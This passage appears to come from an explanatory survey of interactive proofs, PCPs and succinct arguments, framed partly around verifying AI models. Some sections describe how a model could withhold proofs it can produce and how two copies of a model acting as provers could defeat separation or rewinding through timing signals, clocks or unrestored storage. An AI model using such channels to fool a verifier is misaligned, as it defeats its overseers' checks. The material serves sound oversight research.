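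2. *From the middle layer to the inputs.* The extension of the inputs is W(p, q) = 2 + 2p + q, where p selects the gate and q selects its first or second input. The value at 5 is a weighted sum of the two gates, −4 · 6 + 5 · 20 = 76. Since each gate multiplies two inputs, this is the sum of h(p) = (9p − 4) · W(p, 0) · W(p, 1) over p = 0 and p = 1. The prover sends h, which has degree 3. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 76 and draws p = 7, where h is 90.
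3. *From two claims to one.* The verifier knows that 9 · 7 − 4 is 59, but the claim still involves two values, W(7, 0) and W(7, 1). The prover sends the line W(7, q) = 16 + q, which gives 16 and 17. The verifier checks that 59 · 16 · 17 is 90 modulo 101, draws q = 20 and keeps only the claim that W(7, 20) = 36.
4. *At the inputs.* The verifier computes 2 + 14 + 20 = 36 itself and accepts.

In a circuit this small, the verifier could have computed both values in step 3 from the inputs. In a deeper circuit, the number of claims to check would double with each layer, so the verifier merges the two claims into one at each layer.

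A prover that claims 27 has to send a false line in step 1, such as 6 + 15X. As in sum-check, it avoids detection only if the verifier draws a point where a false polynomial equals the true one. There are at most one such point in step 1, three in step 2 and one in step 3, so the total error is at most 5/101.

In a general circuit, the sum in step 2 runs over all pairs of gates in the layer below. Another polynomial, the extension of a table that describes the wiring, picks out the pair that feeds each gate. With up to 2^30 gates in a layer, sum-check takes about 60 rounds per layer, or about 6,000 rounds for a circuit 100 layers deep. If the extensions have degree 1 in each variable, the error is at most 15,000/|F|, or about 6.5 × 10^-15 in the field of 2^61 − 1 elements.

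For an input of length n, the costs grow as follows:

- The honest prover's time is polynomial in S. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), provers of this type may need only a constant or logarithmic factor more time than S.
- The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S.
- The number of rounds is proportional to d · log S, and the messages have a total length of d times a power of log S.
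- The theorem states a soundness error of 1/2, which repetition reduces as usual.

These bounds assume that a short program can describe the wiring, because the verifier has no time to read the whole circuit. If the wiring is irregular, the verifier can do the slow part, evaluating the wiring polynomial at the random points it will use, before it sees the input. This takes time polynomial in S, and the results can be used for only one run, because the prover learns the points during that run and could exploit them in the next.

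Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) report in *How to Prove False Statements* that deployed systems such as Expander build on GKR but replace the verifier's coins with a hash function. They successfully attacked this form of GKR.

### Long computations with little memory

GKR saves work for the verifier only if the circuit is shallow. A program that updates a small memory a million times in sequence becomes a circuit about a million layers deep, and checking its output would take the verifier at least as long as running the program.

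Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum found a protocol for this case in 2016 and published the full version as *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (2021). It covers computations that run in polynomial time and use less than about √n bits of memory on inputs of length n. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the input length.

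The prover divides the computation into pieces by stating what the memory contains at, say, 1,000 evenly spaced moments, so a claim about a million steps becomes 1,000 claims about a thousand steps each. A cheating prover needs only one of these claims to be false, and a verifier that checked ten at random would miss it 99% of the time. The protocol therefore has to turn one false claim into many before the verifier samples, so that checking a few can catch the prover.

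*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* does this with checksums. When the prover has many long computations to defend at once, their intermediate memory states form a table with one row per computation, and the prover first sends a short checksum of the table. Each computation is deterministic, so its starting state fixes the true contents of its row. If the checksum fits no table close to the true one, then any table that fits it has many wrong rows, and a sample will find one. If the checksum does fit a table close to the true one, it fits only one such table, so the prover is committed to it. If any of the original claims was false, at least one short step in that table must be false. A recursive check of the short steps then produces a test that this table fails, so every table that passes both the test and the checksum again differs from the true one in many rows.

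The protocol of Reingold and colleagues also handles computations longer than polynomial, up to n^((log n)^δ) steps for a small constant δ, if the verifier may take any polynomial time and the computation may use polynomial memory. Nobody raised this limit for nearly ten years, until *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) raised it to n^O(√(log n / log log n)). The checksum protocol of June 2026 then raised it to n^O(log n). For n = 1,024, n^(log n) is 2^100. Many computations in PSPACE take even longer, and for those the honest prover's work can still be far greater than the work of finding the answer.

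The known protocols whose verifier runs in almost linear time cover only those polynomial-time computations that have shallow circuits or use little memory. Goldreich asked in 2017 whether memory proportional to n would be low enough. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) still listed as open the closely related question of whether the verifier's time must grow with the square of the memory.

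A polynomial-time problem that needs more than almost linear memory, if one exists, has no doubly efficient proof. An almost linear-time verifier can exchange only an almost linear number of bits, so a program could solve any problem with such a proof by searching the tree of all possible conversations in almost linear memory, as in the proof that interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE. Arguments do cover every polynomial-time computation, but only under a hardness assumption.

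### Training a model to act as the honest prover

In these protocols, the honest prover is an algorithm that someone has written. A machine-learning model that finds answers in its own way does not come with such an algorithm. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving models" to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier that people have designed and shown to be sound.

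The definition combines worst-case soundness with an average-case form of completeness. As in any interactive proof, the soundness error s bounds the probability of a false acceptance for every question and every model. Verifiability replaces completeness, and is the probability that the model gives an answer and gets it accepted when the question comes from a particular distribution. A model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s on that distribution. If the distribution changes, verifiability may fall sharply, but the bound on false acceptances stays the same.

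Amit and colleagues propose two training methods:

- *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate conversations that ended in acceptance. If the protocol is doubly efficient, running its honest prover supplies them. Another source is to build the solution first and derive the question from it, though the model may then learn quirks of the construction.
- *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* lets the model converse with a simulated verifier and reinforces whatever it did in the conversations that the verifier accepted. It needs no examples, but it cannot start from a model that never succeeds.

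If the objective is concave, transcript learning provably converges to a good prover, using a number of samples that grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. Neural networks generally do not have concave objectives.

Their experiment concerns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and a proof consists of the coefficients 1 and −1, since 1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so no larger one exists. This check never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0. The verifier asks no questions and tosses no coins, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn to produce proofs but not whether it can succeed in a long interaction.

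The researchers trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second row shows the honest-prover gap on a small scale. The model answered correctly almost every time but could not prove its answer in about 38% of cases. Of the answers it failed to prove, about 97% were right, so a rejection was very weak evidence of an error. Verifier feedback narrowed the gap slowly, over four million iterations that took more than a month on one graphics processor.

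The model did much better when it wrote out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the coefficients, before its proof. The trained models also proved answers for pairs on which the algorithm needs more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

All of these rates are for a model that is trying to convince the verifier. If a model withheld a proof it could produce, the verifier could not tell this from inability. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with present methods, its own trained model.

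### Later work on trained provers

Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. Many of its uses check the output against a stored answer, which helps in training but gives the user no proof that the answer to a new question is correct. A model trained against a sound verifier cannot learn to get false claims accepted more often than the soundness error allows, however long it trains, because the bound covers every prover. Without such a bound, longer training may make false claims more likely to be accepted.

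In Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier is itself a trained model, which is the main difference from self-proving models. A learned verifier can judge tasks for which nobody has written a checking algorithm, but its error rate on test questions does not bound how often a new prover could make it accept a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes bounds that hold for every prover from average errors, and it studies a human verifier who may carry out the checks incorrectly.

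*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) examines when a good verifier is enough to produce a good prover. A verifier that checks only complete proofs may not help much, because finding a solution to a logical formula may take exponential time even though checking a proposed one is easy. If the verifier can check each step and accepts only steps on one correct path, a prover can try every possible next step, keep the one that passes and continue. The work then grows with the length of the proof multiplied by the number of options per step.

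Training a prover does not extend the set of claims that have efficient proofs. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that self-proving models learn to prove results of computations that already have interactive proofs. The paper's protocols extend doubly efficient proofs to some computations that consult a human judge or a database.

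## Separated provers and fixed proof strings

A single prover, however powerful, can convince a polynomial-time verifier only of statements in PSPACE. The prover can adapt each answer to every question it has seen, and a verifier that prevents this can check more statements. One way to prevent it is to question two provers separately, a model that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. Both provers may have unlimited computing power, and before the protocol starts they may agree on a strategy and share a list of random numbers. Once it starts, neither can send the other a message or see the other's exchange with the verifier. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and whom an interrogator then questions in separate rooms.

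### A game that exposes inconsistent stories

Suppose two provers claim to have a 3 × 3 table of zeros and ones in which every row contains an even number of ones and every column an odd number. No such table exists, because counting by rows makes the total number of ones even and counting by columns makes it odd. The verifier can discover this by questioning the provers:

1. It picks a row and a column at random.
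2. It asks one prover for the three entries in the row and the other prover for the three entries in the column.
3. It accepts if the row has an even number of ones, the column has an odd number, and the provers agree on the cell where the two cross.

A single prover that saw both questions would always pass, because it could choose any value for the shared cell and fill in the rest of the row and column to suit. With separated provers, the row prover's planned answers form a table with even rows, and the column prover's form a table with odd columns. These tables must differ in at least one of the nine cells. The verifier compares that cell with probability 1/9, so the provers pass with probability at most 8/9. Neither shared random numbers, which only let them choose among such plans, nor more computing power can raise this limit. Over 59 rounds with fresh questions, their chance of passing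 every time is below 1/1,024.

This calculation assumes that the rounds happen one after another. If the verifier sends all 59 pairs of questions at once, each prover can base its answer in one round on its questions from other rounds. Raz proved that the error of a two-prover game still falls exponentially even then. Holden and Kalai (2019) report in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* that no such theorem was available for three or more provers.

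### Separation in place of a hard problem

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted cryptography that did not depend on unproved assumptions. In the protocols of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, a prover that could factor large numbers quickly enough could change a value after committing to it. With two provers, keeping them apart can be enough to prevent this.

The arithmetic is modulo 3. The provers share a random number r that the verifier does not know. To commit to a bit m, the verifier tosses a coin and shows it to prover A, who sends m + r for heads and m − r for tails. The verifier learns nothing about m from this message, because r is random. To open the commitment, the verifier asks prover B for r and works out m. To turn a committed 0 into a 1, prover B would have to report r − 1 after heads but r + 1 after tails. It has not seen the coin, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/2. If prover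 A commits to the same bit n times with fresh coins and fresh random numbers, this bound falls to 2^-n.

The bound holds for provers of any power, because prover B cannot compute the result of a coin toss in another room. Ben-Or and colleagues used these commitments, with no hardness assumption, to build proofs for every statement in NP that reveal only that the statement is true.

### How two provers reach NEXP

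Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that two provers can do anything that a larger number can, but they left open whether two can prove more than a single prover can. Babai, Fortnow and Lund settled this in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The paper proves that MIP, the class of sets for which separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of membership, equals NEXP. Since NEXP is known to be larger than NP, some claims that separated provers can prove have no short written proofs. At the time, this was not known for a single prover, because nobody had proved that PSPACE is larger than NP.

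The class cannot be larger than NEXP. A written proof of exponential length can list both provers' answers to every possible question, and a checker with exponential time can test these answers against every sequence of the verifier's coin tosses.

The harder direction starts from a logical formula with 2^s variables, far too large to write out, whose clauses a short program can generate one at a time. Each clause involves three variables, and the provers claim that some assignment satisfies them all. For s = 100, the assignment is a table of about 10^30 bits. Checking random clauses would almost certainly miss a single violated one. The protocol therefore uses sum-check:

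1. The honest provers extend the table of bits to a polynomial of degree 1 in each variable, its low-degree extension.
2. The verifier rewrites "every clause holds" as the claim that a sum of squares is zero. A term is zero if its clause holds and positive if it does not.
3. One prover defends this sum by sum-check. At the end, the verifier has to evaluate a single term at a random point, for which it needs three values of the extension.
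4. The verifier cannot compute those values from a table of 2^s entries, so it asks for them.

This works only if the values in step 4 come from a polynomial of low degree that stays fixed during the questioning. To check the degree, Babai and colleagues designed a test that picks random lines parallel to the axes and checks that the values at sampled points on each line fit a linear function. If the table passes when the verifier samples 700 lines in each direction and 702 points on each, the verifier can be 99.8% confident that fewer than 1% of the lines in any direction have errors at more than 1% of their points. Babai and colleagues prove that a table with few faulty lines agrees with a low-degree polynomial almost everywhere. The verifier can tolerate the remaining errors because it needs values at random points, which are unlikely to be among the faulty ones.

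A second prover lets the verifier check the first prover's answers against a fixed table. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one of the table questions at random and repeats it to the second. The second prover sees only this question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If any of the first prover's q answers to the table questions differs from that table, the verifier detects a mismatch with probability at least 1/q. Repetition reduces the error, even if the provers talk between repetitions, because the bound for each repetition holds whatever happened before.

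The honest provers need a great deal of computing power. Exponential time is enough to prove the result of a deterministic exponential-time computation. For other claims in NEXP, there may be many satisfying assignments, and both provers have to use the same one. They can choose the alphabetically first one, but Babai and colleagues knew of no way to find it in exponential time without a machine that solves NP problems.

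### Proofs that the verifier barely reads

The second prover in this protocol serves only to hold the first to a fixed table, so a verifier that could read the table directly would not need two provers. In a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the prover writes one long string, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places in it. If the statement is true, some string always passes, and if it is false, every string passes with probability at most ε, even if a prover of unlimited power wrote it. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that such strings can prove the same statements as separated provers when the verifier runs in polynomial time and the string may be exponentially long.

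For statements in NP, the string can be much shorter. By the PCP theorem, every true statement in NP has a proof string of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, with an error of at most 1/2. The lecture notes *Lecture 26* trace the theorem to attempts to scale MIP = NEXP down to NP. Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues took an early step in *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, with a protocol for NP that needs few random bits and little communication. Woodcock and colleagues credit the theorem to two 1992 papers by Arora and colleagues.

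The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld shows how a few bits can carry information about a huge string. Take a string with one bit f(x) for every x that is n bits long. The string is linear if there is a hidden list of n bits such that f(x) is always the sum, modulo 2, of the hidden bits that x selects. The verifier chooses x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and accepts if the first two add up to the third. (The sum x + y is also modulo 2, bit by bit.)

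A linear string always passes. A string f that differs from every linear string in at least a share δ of its places fails with probability at least δ. For each linear string, let c be the share of places where f agrees with it minus the share where f differs. No c exceeds 1 − 2δ. A short calculation shows that the squares of the c values add up to 1 and that f passes with probability (1 + the sum of their cubes)/2. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, so it is at most 1 − 2δ, and f passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

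Each repetition reads three more bits, so after q reads the error is at most (1 − δ)^(q/3). For a string that is at least 10% away from linear, the bound is 35% after 30 reads, 3% after 99 and less than 0.1% after 198. These figures are the same whether the string has a thousand bits or 10^30.

A string with one wrong bit will nearly always pass, so the verifier must not rely on any particular position. To learn the value at x, it picks a random r, reads f(x + r) and f(r), and adds them. Each position it reads is random on its own, so if a fraction δ of the string is wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ.

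A simple PCP follows from this test. Any NP statement can be written as the claim that a system of quadratic equations modulo 2 has a solution. The honest prover writes two tables, one with every possible sum of the unknowns and one with every sum of their pairwise products. The verifier tests both tables for linearity and uses a few more reads to check that they encode the same values of the unknowns. It then adds up a random subset of the equations. If the values violate even one equation, they violate this combined equation with probability 1/2, and checking it takes only one value from each table.

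The number of bits the verifier reads doesn't grow with the number of equations, but the proof is very long. For n unknowns, the table of products has 2^(n²) bits, which is 2^100 for ten unknowns. Arora and colleagues reduced the length to a polynomial by encoding the main proof in low-degree tables and using a construction like this one only for the small checks inside it.

### Interactive oracle proofs

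Polynomial length can still be too long in practice. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) describes the best classical PCPs as complex, with a large overhead for the prover, and names interaction as one of two ways to make them simpler. (The other lets the verifier ask for sums over the whole string instead of single places.)

In an interactive oracle proof (IOP), the prover and verifier take turns, with the prover sending long strings and the verifier replying with random numbers. The verifier reads a few places in each string. The prover cannot change a string after sending it, but later strings may depend on the verifier's random numbers. A PCP is an IOP with a single string, and an interactive proof is one whose strings are short enough to read in full. The protocol of Babai and colleagues already combined the two, with a fixed table for the assignment and an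 interactive sum-check for the clauses.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that most practical proof systems start from an IOP. Their example is Flock, which proves that a machine has correctly computed many values of the hash function BLAKE3. An IOP is sound against provers of any power as long as its strings stay fixed. In systems like Flock, the prover fixes each long string by sending a short hash of it instead of the string itself, which turns the proof into an argument.

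### When the provers can communicate

What a polynomial-time verifier can check depends on what the provers share once the questions arrive:

| Provers | Statements they can prove |
|---|---|
| One prover, or several that can talk freely | PSPACE |
| Two or more, sharing only a plan and random numbers | NEXP |
| Two or more, sharing entangled particles | RE |
| Two, with any no-signalling correlations | PSPACE |
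| Polynomially many, with any no-signalling correlations | EXP |

Provers that can talk freely count as one prover. In the table game, a single bit of communication is enough for them to pass every time. The provers agree on a table in which every row has an even number of ones and only the third column is wrong, because it also has an even number. When the verifier asks for that column, the column prover has to flip one entry, and the flip is safe if the entry lies outside the row that the verifier chose. The row prover can use one bit to report whether the verifier asked for row 3, which is enough for the column prover to choose a safe entry.

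The row prover can also send the bit through the timing of its answer. If the verifier questions the column prover only after hearing from the row prover, the row prover can answer slowly when the question is row 3. Babai and colleagues point out this possibility and propose fixing the order and times of all messages in advance.

A proof string that can change after the questions arrive fails for the same reason. In the linearity test, a live prover that answers in place of the string and sees x, y and x + y together can invent two bits and return their sum as the third. It passes every time without having any string, so a PCP with such a prover guarantees nothing. Sum-check does not have this weakness, because its soundness proof allows every answer to depend on all earlier questions.

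### Entangled provers

When two people measure entangled particles far apart, their results can be more strongly correlated than any prior agreement could make them, although neither person can use the particles to send a message. Provers could share such particles before the protocol begins and take them into their separate rooms.

In the table game, which physicists call the Magic Square game, the provers' best chance of passing rises from 8/9 to 1 if they share two entangled pairs of particles. Each of the nine cells stands for a measurement. The three measurements in any row or column are compatible, and their results always have the required parity. Because of the entanglement, both provers get the same result for the cell they share. No table of nine fixed results can meet all the parity requirements, but the provers don't need one because the verifier never asks for more than five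 cells.

*Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2004) showed that entanglement can greatly affect the soundness of two-prover proofs. A soundness proof that assumes unentangled provers therefore does not cover entangled ones, and researchers have to prove soundness again for each protocol. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (Ito and Vidick, 2012) did this for a protocol that covers all of NEXP. Before that, entangled provers were known only to be able to prove everything in PSPACE, since the verifier can ignore all but one of them.

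Entanglement helps honest provers too. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in RE, the class of sets whose members a program can confirm in finite time. Their method turns any computer program into a two-player game. If the program eventually halts, entangled players can win with probability 1 or as close to 1 as they like. Otherwise, they win with probability at most 1/2. Two entangled provers can therefore convince a verifier that a program halts, however long it runs first, although no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

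The honest provers in this theorem need very good entanglement. *Nonlocal games with noisy maximally entangled states are decidable* (2021) proves that if every shared pair of particles has a fixed amount of noise, an algorithm can estimate the best chance of winning, so these games can no longer encode the halting problem. The theorem also depends on how separation is defined mathematically. Ji and colleagues give each prover its own part of a quantum system. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) instead lets the provers act on one common system, as long as the order of their actions makes no difference, and the class becomes coRE, the class of sets whose non-members a program can confirm in finite time.

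### No-signalling provers

A verifier might prefer to make only one physical assumption, that no message passes between the provers. Holden and Kalai define the corresponding strategies as those in which the provers' answers may depend on all the questions together, but the answers of any group of provers, taken alone, contain no information about the questions to the others. These strategies include everything that entangled provers can do, and more.

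These provers also win the table game, which can be shown without quantum theory. In one winning strategy, the shared cell is a random bit, and the rest of the row and column are filled in at random with the right parities. The row prover's answer is then equally likely to be any of the four even rows, whichever column the verifier chose, and the same holds for the column prover. Neither answer reveals the other prover's question, yet the two answers always agree on the shared cell.

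Two no-signalling provers can prove no more than a single prover can. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) shows that they cannot go beyond PSPACE, and earlier work had shown that they can prove everything in it. Holden and Kalai extend the PSPACE limit to up to about √(log n) provers, for protocols with very small error. If the number of provers can grow polynomially with the input, they can prove everything in EXP, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP and contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. They cannot go beyond EXP, because finding the best no-signalling strategy is a linear optimisation problem of exponential size, solvable in exponential time.

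A proof system that is sound against no-signalling provers can also be used with a single machine. The verifier encrypts each prover's questions under a different key and sends them all to that machine. As long as the encryption is secure, the machine can correlate its answers only in a no-signalling way. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum used this to build one-round arguments.

### Keeping two copies of one system apart

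The two provers could be copies of the same AI model, because a two-prover proof already assumes that they have coordinated perfectly. They need to be separated only from the moment a question goes out until the answers are in. Similarity is a problem for the simpler safeguard of running a computation on several machines and comparing the answers. Woodcock and colleagues warn that this method assumes unrelated failures, which is unrealistic when the machines use the same hardware and software.

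Distance can enforce this, because no signal travels faster than light. A verifier could place two stations 3,000 km apart, release both questions at the same moment and reject any answer that arrives more than 10 milliseconds later. An answer that arrives in time cannot depend on the other question, wherever the prover keeps its machines. But honest provers must meet the same time limit, and even stations on opposite sides of the Earth would allow them only about 43 milliseconds. This may be enough to look up a stored value but not for a long computation. Timing also doesn't prevent the provers from sharing entanglement beforehand, so the protocol has to be sound against entangled provers.

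Isolation gives the provers more time, but the verifier has to find every channel between them. Holden and Kalai doubt that anyone knows how to guarantee separate behaviour, even with the provers in different rooms and no link between them. A protocol can tolerate a small leak if its soundness error is low enough. If ordinary provers can pass each other c bits in total during the protocol, they could instead use shared random numbers to guess those bits, and would be right with probability 2^-c. The leak can therefore multiply their chance of success by at most 2^c. If the error is 2^-100, a 20-bit leak raises it to at most 2^-80. One leaked bit removed all protection in the table game, where the error was 8/9.

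Guan and colleagues replace the second prover by letting the verifier rewind the first. If the prover is a program on the verifier's computer, the verifier can save the program's state, ask for a row, restore the saved state and ask for a column. The program answers the second question with no memory of the first, as a separate prover would. Any multi-prover proof works with a rewindable prover at the same soundness error.

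Resetting is also an efficient way to make a prover answer like a fixed string. If the verifier resets the prover before every read, the error stays at the original proof's ε. With two provers and one comparison, the error can rise to as much as 1 − (1 − ε)/q, where q is the number of questions. For ε = 1/3 and 100 questions, that is 99.3%, and reducing it below 1/1,024 takes more than a thousand repetitions.

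Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can use storage that the verifier does not restore. A file on another machine would be enough, and a clock could be too. If the program takes longer on row 3 and can read the time when the next question arrives, it can work out which row the verifier asked for before the reset.

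## Short arguments that rest on a hardness assumption

A verifier can keep two provers apart, or reset one, only if it physically controls them. Without that control, it can have a single prover commit to a long proof string by sending a short hash of it, but the resulting argument is only computationally sound. Verifiers accept this weaker guarantee because proofs much shorter than ordinary written ones probably cannot be sound against every prover.

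### Limits on short proofs

A witness is the written proof of an NP statement. For the claim that a formula with n variables has a solution, the witness is a satisfying assignment of n bits. Goldreich and Håstad (1997) showed in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* that if an interactive proof could replace the witness with a conversation of only c bits, counting both directions, a randomised algorithm could decide the claim without a prover in time 2^O(c) multiplied by a polynomial in n.

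The algorithm estimates the highest acceptance probability any prover can achieve, which is the value of the tree of all possible conversations. The tree has at most about 2^(c+1) positions. The algorithm draws about c · 2^c random coin sequences and evaluates the tree on this sample alone, because the verifier may toss far more coins than it reveals, which would leave too many outcomes to try. For any one prover strategy, the chance that the sample's estimate is off by more than 0.1 shrinks exponentially with the sample size. There are at most 2^(c·2^c) strategies, so a sample of this size is very probably accurate for all of them at once.

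Proofs of √n bits would therefore give an algorithm for satisfiability that runs in time 2^O(√n), while the best known algorithms take time exponential in n. Sum-check is consistent with this limit because its prover sends at least two field elements per variable.

In the graph protocol, the prover sends only one bit per round, while the verifier sends whole graphs. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) gives strong evidence that not every problem in NP has an interactive proof with such short prover messages. If the prover's messages could always be kept to a total length of at most a power of log n, then claims such as "this formula has no solution" would have interactive proofs with a constant number of messages and only slightly more than polynomial length. Most researchers think they do not. If the prover needed only about log n bits and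 an honest prover always convinced the verifier, these claims would even have short written proofs.

Neither result applies to arguments. Both results depend on the prover having no strategy that is likely to convince the verifier of a false statement, whereas in an argument such a strategy may exist as long as it is hard to find. In 1992 Kilian showed that this weaker requirement allows arguments for every NP statement with only a power of log n bits of communication, provided that a sufficiently strong hash function exists.

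### Hash trees

A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one. The widely used SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more strings than hashes, but a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find one.

To commit to a string with eight entries, a1 to a8, the prover builds a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree:

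1. It hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, which gives four hashes.
2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives two.
3. It hashes the last two together and sends the result, the root, to the verifier.

To open the entry a3, the prover sends a3, its neighbour a4, the hash of a1 and a2, and the hash that covers a5 to a8. The verifier uses these to recompute the path from a3 up to the root, which takes three hash evaluations, and checks that the result matches the root it already has.

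A prover that could open a3 both as 0 and as 1 would have two paths that start with different entries and end at the same root. At some step, two different inputs must have given the same hash, so anyone who sees both openings can extract a collision.

The commitment is a 32-byte root however long the string is. For a string of 2^30 entries, the prover opens one entry by sending about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

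### Kilian's argument

Kilian's protocol applies a hash tree to a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the long string of which a verifier reads only a few places. Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, present it in four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a family of them and sends its description.
2. The prover writes the PCP string, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
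3. The verifier tosses the coins that determine which places it will read, and sends them.
4. The prover opens those places.

The verifier accepts if every path leads to the root and the PCP check accepts the opened entries. If the string has 2^30 one-bit entries and the verifier reads 100 of them, the openings take at most about 96 kB, compared with 128 MiB for the whole string.

The prover has to send the root before it sees the coins, so it can only reveal entries it has already fixed. The same method works for interactive oracle proofs, with one root for each long string. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) also analyse such a construction.

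### Soundness by reduction

The soundness theorem for Kilian's argument turns a successful cheating prover into a method for finding collisions. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, prove the tightest known version. Let ℓ be the length of the PCP string. Suppose that a prover running in time T gets a false statement accepted with probability p, and that p exceeds the soundness error of the PCP by δ. Then an explicitly described algorithm finds a collision with probability at least δ/2, in time proportional to (ℓ/δ) · T. It works as follows:

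1. Run the prover until it sends the root, and save its state.
2. Give it fresh random coins. If it opens the requested places correctly, copy the entries into a table.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat step 2, for a total of 2ℓ/δ runs.
4. Run the prover once more with fresh coins and compare its answers with the table.

The table is a fixed string and the statement is false, so the table passes the PCP check on the last set of coins with probability at most the PCP's soundness error. So there is a probability of at least δ that the prover passes in step 4 while the table would fail on the same coins. This can happen only if the prover opens an entry that is missing from the table or contradicts it.

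If the prover correctly opens a given entry with probability w in each run, the probability that it fails to do so in N runs and then succeeds in the last run is w(1 − w)^N, which is at most 1/N. The probability that any of the ℓ entries is missing in this way is therefore at most ℓ/N, which is δ/2 for N = 2ℓ/δ. With the remaining probability of at least δ/2, the prover has opened the same place in two ways, and the two paths contain a collision.

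The resets occur only in this proof, so Kilian's verifier can deal with a prover on a distant machine that it does not control. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the verifier itself has to reset the prover.

The table can also show that the prover has a witness. This matters for a claim such as "some string has the hash y", which is almost certainly true whether or not anybody knows such a string. If the argument is only sound, the verifier learns nothing useful by accepting it. Many PCPs have a method for computing a witness from any proof that passes the check often enough. Applying this method to the table produces a string with the hash y, so a prover that regularly convinces the verifier must have had the means to find one.

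### What a 256-bit hash guarantees

An attacker with no special insight into a hash function can only hash many inputs and look for a match. Among t inputs there are about t²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2^-256, so a collision takes about 2^128 evaluations. A machine computing 10^21 hashes per second would need about 11 billion years.

The soundness theorem preserves only part of this margin, because the collision finder takes much longer than the prover it runs. In slides on the same work, Chiesa and colleagues calculate the hash length needed for a soundness error of 2^-40 against provers that take 2^60 steps, with a PCP string of 2^30 entries. Under the theorem, the hash needs 322 bits. If they instead treat the hash as an ideal random function and let the security proof observe every input the prover hashes, 162 bits are enough, because the proof no longer has to rerun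 the prover. They attribute the difference to these reruns, which they call rewinding.

A second theorem by Chiesa and colleagues reduces this loss considerably. It bounds the collision finder's average running time instead of its maximum, and it requires a PCP verifier that chooses all its query positions in advance. The collision finder reruns the prover only after a successful run, and only with coins that make the verifier query an entry the finder has just seen. This reduces the factor ℓ/δ to a logarithm. An algorithm that makes t evaluations on average finds a collision in an ideal 256-bit hash with probability at most t/2^128. For a verifier that reads 100 entries and the same prover of 2^60 steps, the hash's contribution to the error is roughly 2^-55, so a 256-bit hash meets the target after all.

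Some of the overhead may be unavoidable with current methods. Chiesa and colleagues show that a much better bound of the first kind would also improve the analysis of Schnorr's identification protocol, a simpler protocol that cryptographers have studied for decades.

### Arguments that depend on a destroyed secret

Some arguments, such as Pinocchio and Groth16, are only a few hundred bytes long. Both turn a whole circuit into one equation between polynomials and check it at a single point that nobody knows (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022, *A Review of zk-SNARKs*).

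Take the claim that 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, computed modulo 101 as 2 · 3 = 6 and then 6 · 4 = 24. The prover encodes the two multiplications in three lines, whose values at X = 1 belong to the first multiplication and whose values at X = 2 belong to the second:

- the left inputs, 2 and 6, give 4X − 2
- the right inputs, 3 and 4, give X + 2
- the outputs, 6 and 24, give 18X − 12

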